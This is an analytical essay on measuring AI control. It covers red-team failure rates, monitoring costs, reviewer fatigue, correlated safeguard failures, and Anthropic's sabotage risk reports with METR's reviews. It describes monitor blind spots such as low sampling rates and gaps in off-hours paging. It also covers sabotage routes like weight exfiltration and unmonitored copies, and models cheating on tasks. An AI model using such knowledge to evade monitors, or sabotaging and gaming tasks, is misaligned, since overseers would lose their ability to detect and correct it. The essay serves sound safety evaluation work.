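Three successes in 300 attempts against none in 300 looks like a clear difference, but it could easily be luck. If the two settings were equally safe, each of the three successes would have been about as likely to occur under one as under the other. The chance that all three fell under the lenient setting is

(300/600) × (299/599) × (298/598) ≈ 0.12

Statisticians call this a one-sided exact test. By the usual 5% standard, a result that would occur by chance 12% of the time does not establish a difference. Five successes against none would establish one, because that result would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But even if the true failure rates were exactly 1% and zero, 300 attempts per setting would produce five or more successes less than one time in five.

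How much more testing the company needs depends on how far apart the settings' true rates are. If the rates are 1% and 0.1%, about 1,000 attempts per setting would give it a better than 80% chance of a clear result. If they are 1% and 0.5%, it would need about 3,700 per setting. These figures assume independent attempts, so the extra attempts should come from new scenarios.

Before running fresh attacks against the strict setting, the company can do a quicker check by looking up the scores of the three attacks that got past the lenient one. Any action that scores above 70 also scores above 50, so the strict setting flags everything the lenient one does. It would also have flagged all three attacks if they scored 68, 61 and 57, but would have missed any that scored 20. Using the same attacks for both thresholds removes much of the luck from the comparison. However, a red team facing the lenient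 setting may stop improving an attack once it scores just under 70, even if more work could have got the score below 50. The strict setting therefore still needs to be tested with fresh attacks from a team trying to beat it.

The company may not need a firm comparison. Suppose it assumes that the agent will make one attempt during the 90 days. If the lenient setting's true failure rate were 0.1%, three or more successes in 300 would happen only about 0.4% of the time. On that assumption, the company can rule out the lenient setting regardless of how the strict one performs. It would learn more by spending the remaining test budget on the strict setting, which has not yet been shown to meet the 0.1% limit.

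### What monitoring costs in practice

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives one of the few public figures for how much computing monitoring adds. It estimates an increase of roughly 20% in the inference computing that the monitoring covers, meaning the computing used to run models rather than train them. The added computing varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not charge customers for it.

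For the coding agent, suppose each task uses $1 of computing, or $900,000 over the 90 days. At OpenAI's rate of 20%, monitoring would add $180,000. If reviewers cost $80 an hour, reviewing the lenient setting's flags would cost another $180,000, and reviewing the strict setting's flags would cost $900,000, as much as running the agent. OpenAI's rate may not apply to another company's system, but counting only computing can leave out most of the expense of monitoring.

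OpenAI also says that its new security requirements for research brought "great cost and delays". It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, and many workloads involving its Astra model were still waiting for secure environments in August. Some of this expense and delay came from isolating the models rather than monitoring them, and OpenAI does not give a total.

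False alarms can interrupt legitimate work. When OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, so a harmless action that takes an hour to explain can stop a training run. Customers can lose work as well. OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, says that the monitor can flag legitimate activity and that OpenAI's programming interface offers no general way to resume a conversation the monitor has stopped. The monitor also works after the fact, so it may interrupt a customer's work without preventing the action it flagged.

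OpenAI tries to limit this burden by starting with checks that take little compute. In OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the first layer consists of probes that read the model's internal activity. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts more false alarms as a result. A model then reviews what they flag, and an investigative agent examines whatever still looks suspicious before a person is alerted. For the coding agent, an automated reviewer that correctly dismissed four in five of the strict setting's false alarms would cut human review from 125 hours a day to 25. The company would also have to check how many real attacks the reviewer dismissed.

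OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear, which gives it some idea of what they miss. If the probes missed 20 attacks, the sample would contain one on average, and would contain none 36% of the time (0.95^20). This is a reasonable check for common failures but a poor one for a single attack. NDTV Profit reports that activity from the largest training runs and from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, goes straight to the model reviewer without going through the probes first.

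Even with these layers, false alarms limit how quickly OpenAI responds. Only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. Alerts from other traffic page people during working hours, except that paging is off for internal Codex traffic. If the company with the coding agent paged people only during working hours, an alert at 6 p.m. on Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. The delay does little harm if the monitor holds the task until someone reviews it, but if the monitor only raises an alarm, the agent would keep running all weekend.

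A developer can also make a model easier to monitor by using more computing power. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. A smaller model that reasons for longer may match a larger model's results and give the monitor more to read, but it needs extra computing power, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

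Low false alarm rates are possible, at least for some systems. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor processed tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts that needed human review, many of them from deliberate red-teaming. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 sessions, a hundredth of the lenient setting's rate. At that rate, the company with the coding agent would review one flag a day.

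A monitor that misses most attacks can also have a very low alarm rate, though. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many cases its monitor missed in real traffic, and would need more targeted control evaluations and red-teaming to do so. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's October account still gave no detection rates. Outsiders therefore know roughly what the computing costs, but cannot place OpenAI's monitor on a trade-off curve between safety and usefulness.

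### Reviewer fatigue

The calculations so far assume that people review the 500th flag of the day as well as the first. Studies of other kinds of work suggest that they won't. In Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour.

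Rare targets are also harder to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in images that resembled airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. The coding agent's reviewers would have a much harder job, because the strict setting produces about 45,000 false alarms over 90 days, and if the agent makes one attempt, they would have to find one real flag among them.

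The size of this effect depends on the task. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could take back an answer they had given too quickly. Reading an agent's log is also slower and more deliberate than glancing at an image. The company could still let reviewers reopen a task they have just approved, but this only helps if the task pauses for a few minutes after approval.

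Medicine offers a closer comparison, because doctors have to judge whether a warning matters. In their review *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were right, since the alerts often did not apply to the patient, but people who correctly dismiss nearly every warning get into the habit of doing so.

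Reviewer fatigue can make a stricter monitor less safe. Suppose the monitor flags 99% of attacks under a lenient setting and 99.9% under a strict one. The lenient setting produces 100 flags a day, and reviewers recognise 99% of the flagged attacks. The strict setting produces 500 flags a day, and tired reviewers recognise only 95%. The lenient setting then lets through about 2% of attacks (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), and the strict one about 5% (1 − 0.999 × 0.95). The lenient setting would be both safer and more useful, although the monitor on its own catches more attacks under the strict setting.

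Understaffing has the same effect. If the company adopts the strict setting but pays for only 50 hours of review a day, reviewers either have 6 minutes per flag instead of 15 or fall 75 hours further behind every day. The company therefore has to test the reviewers and the monitor together, at the number of flags they will face. Unannounced red-team attempts in the queue help measure fatigue and may also reduce it by making realistic attacks less rare.

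### Two ways to choose a setting

One rule is to discard every setting that has not been shown to keep the risk below the acceptance level of 0.1%, then pick the most useful of the rest. If the company assumes one attempt, the lenient setting fails. The strict setting also fails for now, because its upper bound is 1.0%. The company would have to test more, add another safeguard, remove some of the agent's permissions or not deploy it.

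The other rule is to trade safety and usefulness at a fixed price. Compared with the lenient setting, the strict one needs 100 more hours of review a day, at $80 an hour, and leaves 160 more tasks a day unfinished. If each task is worth $20, the strict setting costs about $1 million more over the 90 days. At the measured rates, it lowers the chance of a leak by one percentage point. If a leak would cost $20 million, that reduction is worth $200,000, so the company should choose the lenient setting. If a leak would cost $200 million, the reduction is worth $2 million, so the company should choose the strict one.

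A fixed price helps by making the company compare what each safeguard costs with what it prevents, and by treating small improvements consistently. Under a ceiling alone, a company at 0.09% has no reason to reach 0.01%, even if the improvement costs $100 and a leak would cost $200 million. A ceiling also puts 0.099% and 0.101% on opposite sides of the limit, although no test could distinguish them.

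Under the price rule, enough usefulness can justify almost any risk. If an upgrade made the agent worth another $3 million, the company could accept an extra 1.5 percentage points of risk of the $200 million leak, and that increase alone is 15 times its whole acceptance level. The people who estimate the agent's value usually want to launch it, while the customers whose data would leak get little of the benefit. Nobody has a credible price for a catastrophe. A ceiling fixed in advance is harder to bargain away, and it matches the form of the safety claim, which is that the risk is below a stated level.

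The company can apply both rules in order, as British regulators do when they combine an upper limit on risk with a duty to keep reducing it where practicable. It first discards the settings that have not met the ceiling, then uses the price to choose among the rest and to decide whether another safeguard is worth adding. The order matters because a company that starts with the price will already want a particular setting to pass when it checks the ceiling.

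## From a failure rate to an overall risk

If the agent is certain to try to leak data, the strict setting doesn't meet the company's limit, because up to 1.0% of attempts could succeed and the company accepts only a 0.1% chance of a leak. But the agent may never try, or it may try a hundred times. The company therefore has to combine the failure rate with the chance that the agent tries at all and the number of attempts it makes. If it wants to limit expected harm, it also needs to know how much harm a leak would do.

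### How the factors combine

In their simplest form, the factors combine like this:

P(leak) = P(the agent attempts a leak) × P(at least one attempt succeeds, if it does)

Expected harm = P(leak) × average cost of a leak

The failure rate covers only a single attempt, so the chance that at least one succeeds also depends on how often the agent tries and on what the company does when it catches an attempt.

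Whether the agent attempts a leak depends mostly on the model. Every copy runs on the same weights, so if one copy has bad aims, the others probably do too. The company therefore can't assume that only a few copies have them.

An agent might also misbehave only in rare circumstances. If one task in a million prompted it to attempt a leak, the chance of at least one attempt in 900,000 tasks would be about 59%. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate would have to be below about 1 in 17.5 million tasks. To support such a rate, evaluators would have to run more than 50 million honeypots without seeing a single bad action, and the agent would have to mistake every one for real work. In practice, evaluators have to use judgement to estimate the chance of an attempt.

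The cost of a leak is also easy to underestimate. A 0.1% chance of a leak keeps expected harm within a $20,000 ceiling only if the average leak costs no more than $20 million. A red team that scores a point for leaking any data has no reason to target the most valuable database, but a hostile agent with one good opportunity might.

### Assuming an attempt or estimating its chance

A pure control argument sets the chance of an attempt to 100%. Suppose the company's experts instead put it at 5% over the 90 days, and assume for now that the agent would make only one attempt. The company multiplies each upper bound from its tests by 5%:

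| Test result | Risk if an attempt is certain | Risk if the chance of an attempt is 5% | Highest chance of an attempt that still meets 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict setting, independent attempts | 1.0% | 0.05% (passes) | 10% |
| Strict setting, correlation of 0.1 within scenarios | 2.4% | 0.12% (fails) | 4% |
| Lenient setting, independent attempts | 2.6% | 0.13% (fails) | 4% |
| Strict setting, attempts in a scenario always succeed or fail together | 14% | 0.7% (fails) | 0.7% |

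The strict setting now passes only if the red team's attempts were nearly independent. A correlation of 0.1 between attempts would make it fail, and the company could not have detected that correlation in 300 identical outcomes.

The 0.05% is no longer a 95% bound, because the experts' 5%, unlike the 1.0%, has no known error rate. If the real chance of an attempt is 20%, the risk under the strict setting could be 0.2%, twice the acceptance level. The company should report the test result and the experts' judgement separately, along with the highest chance of an attempt at which the safety case still holds, which is 10% here. A reviewer who disagrees with the 5% estimate can then judge whether the chance is plausibly no higher than 10%.

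The experts also need to give their figure before they see the test results. If they saw the results first, they would know that any figure up to 10% lets the strict setting pass, and few people could honestly say whether their estimate was 8% or 12%.

The argument also no longer rests on control alone. The safeguards bring the risk down to 1.0%, and the remaining factor of 20 has to come from trust in the agent. The safety case therefore needs another claim, with its own evidence and defeaters, that the chance of an attempt is at most 5%. Balesni and colleagues would use trust only as support, but here the case fails without it. One confirmed attempt would put the risk of the next one back at 1.0%.

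An estimate of how likely the model is to make an attempt is still useful. A company that assumes an attempt is certain may reject a deployment that is quite safe, and it will treat a model with a good record the same as one that has misbehaved for months. The company can use the estimate to decide which deployment deserves more testing, but not to decide whether the ceiling has been met.

### The factors in Anthropic's August 2026 report

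Anthropic breaks down the risk from its models in a similar way in its August 2026 report, but with verbal ratings in place of numbers. As thezvi describes, Anthropic treats misalignment as a property of a particular computation, so a model can be misaligned in one context and not in another. Anthropic adds up the harm it expects from three types of misalignment:

- Known misalignment is any that Anthropic has reason to think exists.
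- Unknown pervasive misalignment would occur across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing would probably reveal it.
- Unknown context-dependent misalignment would occur only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss.

For each type, Anthropic multiplies the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm left unmitigated. The two unknown types include only severe misalignment, which could contribute to one of the eight routes to catastrophe Anthropic lists. Anthropic adds separate terms for unlisted routes and for misalignment that someone deliberately creates, and argues that both terms are small.

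| Type | Probability that it occurs | Expected harm if it does | Fraction left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low, because the behaviour seen so far was not catastrophic | Low, because monitoring would probably catch one of several attempts |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low, given experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and alignment assessments | No separate rating | Somewhat low, with little confidence |
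| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when combined with expected harm, on weaker versions of the same arguments | Included in the rating for probability | Low, for the same reason as known misalignment |

A control evaluation mainly informs the last column. The first column depends on evidence about whether the model can be trusted, and the harm depends on what the model could do if nothing stopped it. For the coding agent, the corresponding values would be the 5% chance of an attempt, the harm from a leak and the 1.0% failure rate.

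The formula is true by definition, as thezvi points out, and it helps only if someone can measure the factors. Verbal ratings make it less useful still, because nobody can work out whether "very low" times "somewhat low" is less than 0.1%.

Anthropic claims that its safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. thezvi disagrees, because such misalignment has already escaped detection, which makes it less likely that anyone has mitigated it. The probability of the misalignment and the fraction of harm left unmitigated then rise together, so multiplying their separate averages underestimates the risk, even if each is measured accurately.

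Multiplying the average chance of an attempt by the average success rate could understate the coding agent's risk by a factor of ten. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent is much better at hiding its aims and actions than the company believes. If it is, it has a 50% chance of attempting a leak, and 10% of attempts succeed. If it isn't, both chances are practically zero. Averaged over the two cases, the chance of an attempt is 5% and the success rate is 1%, so their product is 0.05%. The actual risk is 10% × 50% × 10%, or 0.5%.

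The company avoids this error if its failure rate describes a hostile agent attacking as well as it can. A red team as good as that agent would have measured 10%, not 1%. So the elicitation assumption matters even more when the company multiplies the failure rate to estimate overall risk.

### What happens after a failed attempt

The 0.05% figure is also based on a single attempt. With repeated attempts, the risk depends on whether the company shuts the agent down the first time it catches one, as in the worked example from Balesni and colleagues. Suppose the agent would make 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success. If the company only blocks the failed attempts, the chance of at least one leak is 63% (1 − 0.99^100). If it catches every failed attempt and shuts the agent down at the first, the chance is about 1%. Even with only a 5% chance that the agent is hostile, the 63% gives an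 overall risk of about 3%.

Most deployments would fall between these extremes, because an attempt can fail without anyone noticing. The agent might make a mistake, or a network rule might block a connection without raising an alarm. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and c the chance that it fails and leads the company to end the deployment. If the agent keeps trying, its chance of ever succeeding approaches s/(s + c). For s = 1% and at most 100 attempts, the results are:

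| Share of failed attempts that end the deployment | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0% | 63% |

Catching half the failed attempts is nearly as good as catching all of them, provided the company ends the deployment whenever it catches one. The bottom row applies to a company that takes no action, even if it detects every attempt.

These figures are based on the assumption that attempts are independent. The real chance may be lower if the agent repeats a failed trick, since it gains little by doing so, or higher if it learns from each failure what the monitor notices.

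The company has to stop every copy quickly. If 200 copies each made a separate attempt before anyone acted on the first alarm, the chance of a leak would be 87%. Repairing the monitor after each catch and restarting the same agent also raises the risk. If the repairs don't help, the chance of a leak reaches about 10% by the tenth attempt.

Anthropic's August argument relies on repeated attempts. Anthropic expects that a misaligned model inside the company would need to take several harmful actions and that some of them would be monitored, so it would probably detect at least one and respond in time. The number of actions needed for detection depends on how much traffic is monitored. Anthropic samples some internal traffic at a rate of 0.2%. At that rate, it would take about 1,500 attempts for even a monitor that recognises every attack it reads to have a 95% chance of catching one. According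 to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the recent cyber incidents all happened on the kind of traffic sampled at 0.2%.

A flag also has to reach someone who will act on it. The second stage of Anthropic's monitoring cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but thezvi notes that in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. Researchers then review about 50 of the remaining records by hand each week. thezvi also doubts the argument because Anthropic already detects and tolerates some misalignment, so nobody would end a deployment over the first sign of a dangerous kind unless it looked different from the familiar kind.

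The first catch can also come very late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth to the three incidents described earlier, in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests. It happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set in which the model also had internet access, and staff came across it while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, so the case is weak evidence of how long a model that was trying to hide could go unnoticed. But the seven-month delay was more than twice as long as the coding agent's whole deployment.

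A late catch is still useful when the company can undo the harm. If the agent plants five security flaws and a reviewer finds one in the third week, the company can search for the other four before anyone exploits them. Anthropic therefore argues separately about reversible threats and irreversible ones, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic found its evidence more reassuring about harm that required long, reliable evasion than about harm from one-off actions. An irreversible harm such as a data leak can result from a one-off action.

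### Why layers of safeguards don't simply multiply

The company could try to lower the failure rate by adding a second safeguard, such as a filter model that reads everything leaving the network. If the monitor misses 1% of attacks and the filter misses 1%, multiplying the two gives a combined miss rate of 0.01%. At that rate, the deployment would pass easily even if an attempt were assumed to be certain.

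Multiplying the layers' failure rates makes sense only if an attack has to beat both layers. Reviewers who see only what the monitor flags are not a second layer in this sense. They never see the attacks it misses, and their own mistakes add to the monitor's.

Even two real layers may fail together, as the independently written programs described earlier did. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Industries add redundant parts so that a system keeps working when one part fails, but a single root cause can make several parts fail at once (Govardhan Rao, 2026). For example, one flood can disable two backup generators in the same basement.

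Such failures are easy to leave out of a calculation. Procedures prepared for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, define them as dependent failures whose causes analysts have not explicitly included in their system model. A diagram with one box for the monitor failing and one for the filter failing will give 0.01% unless someone adds a box for causes that could make both fail.

Software makes the problem worse because every copy of a program contains the same design defects from the start, whereas identical pumps wear out at different times. Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994) set out a way to search computer-based reactor protection systems for shared weaknesses, because those systems were coming to contain more software. The regulator, the NRC, still treats hidden design defects as a separate problem, and its *Guidance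 for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) is the ninth revision of its instructions to reviewers on the subject.

A simple way to include common causes is the beta factor, β, the share of each layer's failures that come from a cause affecting all the layers. If each of n layers fails with probability q, the chance that they all fail is roughly

βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

For layers that each miss 1% of attacks, this gives:

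| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

If a tenth of the failures have a common cause (β = 10%), two layers just miss the company's acceptance level, and a third barely reduces the risk because adding layers cannot bring it below βq, which is 0.1% here. With ten independent layers, the calculated chance of total failure would be 1 in 100 billion billion, but a β of only 1% raises it to 1 in 10,000.

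AI safeguards can fail from a common cause if several of them run on the same model or on closely related ones. According to thezvi, Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.8 both to review internal code changes and as one of its monitors. If Opus 4.8 mistakes an agent's harmful change for a routine fix during review, it may make the same mistake as a monitor. Some errors will differ because the two roles come with different instructions and information. The number of shared errors has to be tested, because a low miss rate for each role on its own doesn't show how often both miss the same change.

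Ordinary administration can also cause safeguards to fail together. At Anthropic, one setting switched off both the biological filters and the log of their flags. Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could still check for misuse afterwards. It ran another classifier over them and found no concerning misuse in the 62 flagged transcripts that did not come from red-teaming.

The company can measure the overlap between its layers by collecting attacks that beat the monitor and running them against the filter. Suppose it collects 40, and the filter misses 10. The combined miss rate is then about 1% × 25%, or 0.25%, which is 25 times the figure from simple multiplication. If the filter catches all 40, its miss rate on such attacks could still be as high as 7%, for a combined rate of about 0.07%. That would meet the acceptance level if the monitor's 1% were exact. But when only 1 attack in 100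 beats the monitor, collecting 40 takes about 4,000 attempts, more than the 3,000 consecutive failed attacks that would have established 0.1% directly. The method saves work only if attacking the monitor alone takes much less work than attacking the whole system.

Layers that fail for different reasons protect better than more layers of the same kind. A network rule that blocks all outside connections does not depend on any model's judgement, so a disguise that fools the monitor won't get past the rule. A misconfiguration can make the rule fail, but that would not by itself stop the monitor from working. The layers are no longer independent if the agent has permission to edit both the network settings and the monitor's code.

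## Anthropic's risk reports as worked cases

The company with the coding agent worries about one harm, and it can count how often a red team causes it. Anthropic has tried to assess the risk that its own models will contribute to a catastrophe, which is much harder to measure. The five documents it published on the subject between October 2025 and August 2026 contain the most detailed public arguments of this kind, and they show how much weight a developer puts on its safeguards in practice.

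Much of the argument concerns sabotage, which Anthropic uses to mean a model using its access to an organisation's systems, on its own initiative, in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. The model might be pursuing lasting hidden goals or goals that appear only in unusual situations, or it might act by mistake.

### The pilot report: a model too unreliable to be dangerous

In its October 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) put the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 at "very low, but not completely negligible". No decision depended on the result, because Opus 4 was below the capability level at which Anthropic's policy would have required an argument about sabotage risk. Anthropic gave no probability because it did not think anyone understood the routes to harm well enough for its staff to agree on one.

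The argument had three main claims:

- Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

Two of these claims are about inability and one is about trust. Safeguards came after them in the argument, and Anthropic thought fairly simple ones would be enough because the model would make visible mistakes. A handful of clear sabotage attempts could lead Anthropic to withdraw the model, modify it or monitor it much more closely, so a model whose plan needed many steps would have to get nearly all of them right.

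That reasoning gives little assurance against harms that need only one step. Of the nine routes to harm in the pilot, Anthropic thought it had done least to prevent leaks of confidential information, since a model needs little skill to publish what it can already read. Anthropic ran 11 invented scenarios, ten times each, in which Opus 4 found evidence of serious wrongdoing at a fictional AI company. The model leaked nothing, but if runs of the same scenario always turn out alike, the 110 runs amount to only 11 independent trials, and the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is about 24%. Anthropic could accept this gap because a leak is far from a catastrophe, but the company with the coding agent could not, because a leak is the harm its safety case has to rule out.

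The pilot includes one trial that resembles a control evaluation. Anthropic asked a version of Opus 4, one that does not refuse harmful requests, to try to set up an unauthorised copy of itself on the company's systems. The model achieved little without setting off the security tools. Anthropic calls the trial informal and very small, and gives no failure rate.

Anthropic also listed safeguards it had not yet built. It estimated that automatically monitoring most internal use, and being able to stop a model's output, could cut the remaining risk by more than a factor of ten. If so, more than nine-tenths of that risk existed because Anthropic had not finished building this safeguard.

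### Eight routes to harm

Four months later, in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again rated the risk "very low but not negligible". It could no longer argue that the model failed at anything longer than tens of minutes, because Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that take a specialist hours, though not with full reliability. The new argument had four claims:

- Anthropic's current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
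- Anthropic's alignment assessment, which combined simulated scenarios, study of the model's internal workings and monitoring of real use, found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment.
- Opus 4.6 is too limited at reasoning without writing it down, and at carrying out long plans, to do ambitious harm easily under the existing safeguards.

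Only the last claim mentions safeguards, and most of its evidence concerns the model's abilities. For example, without written reasoning, Opus 4.6 solved about half of the maths problems that take a person 2.4 minutes. When each problem was repeated, it solved about half of those that take 3.3 minutes. Anthropic infers that the model could not sustain the reasoning needed to work out a complicated sabotage plan without writing it down.

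To support the claim about training, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 read the company's reinforcement learning environments and score how strongly each might encourage a model to seek power or wide influence over the world. No environment scored above 18 out of 100, although the check failed to run on a small minority.

Anthropic then went through eight routes by which sabotage could prepare the way for a catastrophe. It rated how much reassurance it drew from the model's apparent lack of bad goals, and how much from monitoring and related safeguards:

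| Route | Bad actions needed | Lack of bad goals | Monitoring and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research slightly badly, over and over | Many, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hiding security holes in code for later models to use | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | A moderate number, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |
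| Copying model weights to an outside server and running there | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running an unmonitored copy inside Anthropic for a long time | A moderate number, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting the information that reaches government decision-makers | Many, moderately complex | Strong | Weak |

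Anthropic does not rate monitoring as strong for any route, and it never rates monitoring above the evidence about goals. It says its argument from safeguards does not directly cover the first route, because no single piece of slightly poor work looks like an attack. The last two routes run through other organisations, which Anthropic can barely monitor, so it relies on the customer to notice suspicious reasoning or clumsy actions.

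For the eight routes that appear in both reports, Anthropic also lowered seven ratings in the second report, dropped an eighth factor that it had rated moderate, and raised no ratings. The rating for monitoring fell from strong to moderate for copied weights and from moderate to weak for governments. The rating for extra security on the weights fell from moderate to weak. So did the rating for Anthropic's limited dependence on AI for safety research, as its estimate of how much a model could slow down an experiment rose from three times to four. The second report no longer listed leaks as a route.

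Anthropic did not lower any of its ratings for the claim that its models lack bad goals, and its overall verdict stayed practically the same. Either the first estimate left a large margin for error, or the conclusion relied on the evidence about goals as other evidence weakened. Readers cannot tell which from a verbal rating.

### What the monitoring could catch

Anthropic had tested its monitoring by February, though only in part. A supervisor based on Opus 4.5 checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for more than 90% of employees. Anthropic gives its detection rates on four sets of attacks:

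| Attacks | Number | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle attacks in synthetic sessions | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attacks written by an older Claude model | 37 | 100% |
| Attacks supplied by outside researchers | 46 | 98% |
| Real sessions that people edited to include an attack | 5 | 100% |

The most realistic set is also the smallest, with only five attacks. The supervisor caught all five, but by the same 95% bound as before, it could still miss as many as 45% of such attacks. The editors did not revise these attacks in response to what the supervisor caught, so the test provides little evidence about how well it would catch a model that had learned how the supervisor behaves.

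The supervisor could flag only the actions it read. At the minimum sampling rate of 10%, with 91% detection, it would flag a single harmful action about 9% of the time and at least one of ten such actions in separate sessions about 61% of the time. The true figures could be higher, because the supervisor also read the earlier actions in each session it checked. Even so, the calculation explains why Anthropic finds monitoring more reassuring about long plans than about single actions.

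The supervisor produced around 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common false alarms, a third summarised what was left, and one researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had not tested the second model, and acknowledges that it never tested the whole sequence from start to finish. Without that test, the failure rate of the monitoring as a whole is unknown.

Other layers had weaknesses too. Claude Code asked users to approve unfamiliar commands, but Anthropic found that this review seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant. Users almost never saw malicious commands and had stopped being careful. Most users approved code changes automatically. Some security measures did not depend on anyone reading the agent's work, such as limits on outgoing data and a second person's approval for access to model weights. But Anthropic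 designed these measures to stop criminals and unsophisticated insiders, excluding insiders with standing access to the systems that handle the weights.

### The general report

Also in February, Anthropic published the first general Risk Report under its rewritten policy. Anthropic assessed the company's activities as a whole, including models it runs only internally, and rated four risks:

- sabotage: very low but not negligible;
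- automated research that speeds up technical progress dangerously: very low;
- help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons: very low but not negligible;
- help with new kinds of such weapons: low, with substantial uncertainty.

The sabotage chapter repeats the argument about Opus 4.6, so it is not a second, independent finding. But it gives a better idea of the size of the harm. Anthropic concentrates on sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half, say from 2% to 3%, which would add about half as much expected harm as the original risk.

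The four arguments use safeguards differently. For known weapons, Anthropic describes filters that block dangerous answers in real time, rewards for outsiders who find ways past them, and a search for publicly known weaknesses. This argument is much closer to a control argument than the sabotage chapter is, although the opponent is a malicious user rather than the model. For automated research and new weapons, Anthropic relies mainly on its judgement that Opus 4.6 is not capable enough.

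For each risk, Anthropic considers both the marginal risk from its own models and the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices. It concludes that its continued work passes a cost-benefit test for society because the work keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. Anthropic judges those benefits itself and has an obvious interest in the answer.

### METR's reviews

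METR reviewed both sabotage reports. For the first, METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and sample data from the alignment tests, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions and arranged to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

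The list led to a correction. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A model that has learned not to write down bad intentions gives a monitor less to find, so the mistake affected the evidence about both the model's goals and the safeguards. Anthropic blamed internal miscommunication and said it had moved away from this kind of training in newer models.

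METR agreed that the risk was low on all nine routes. Its list of significant objections shrank from six to three as METR and Anthropic revised their documents. METR still thought that Opus 4 might recognise tests, or pursue bad goals, without reasoning that a monitor could read. It also objected that Anthropic had not explained how it decided that targeted sabotage and data poisoning would be complicated. This is a serious gap, because the model's unreliability protects Anthropic only if the harm is hard to carry out.

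For the February report on Opus 4.6, METR again saw the full text, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with the overall rating and with the assessment of five routes, but only "mostly" agreed about the other three: constant poor work on safety research, poisoned training data and government decisions. Anthropic rated the lack of bad goals as strong for only those three, and METR did not think the alignment assessment was sensitive enough to support that much confidence.

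METR doubted Anthropic's audits partly because Opus 4.6 had cheated on tasks, though such cheating is far from sabotage. When METR measured how long a task the models could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although its methods for the two models were not identical. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs.

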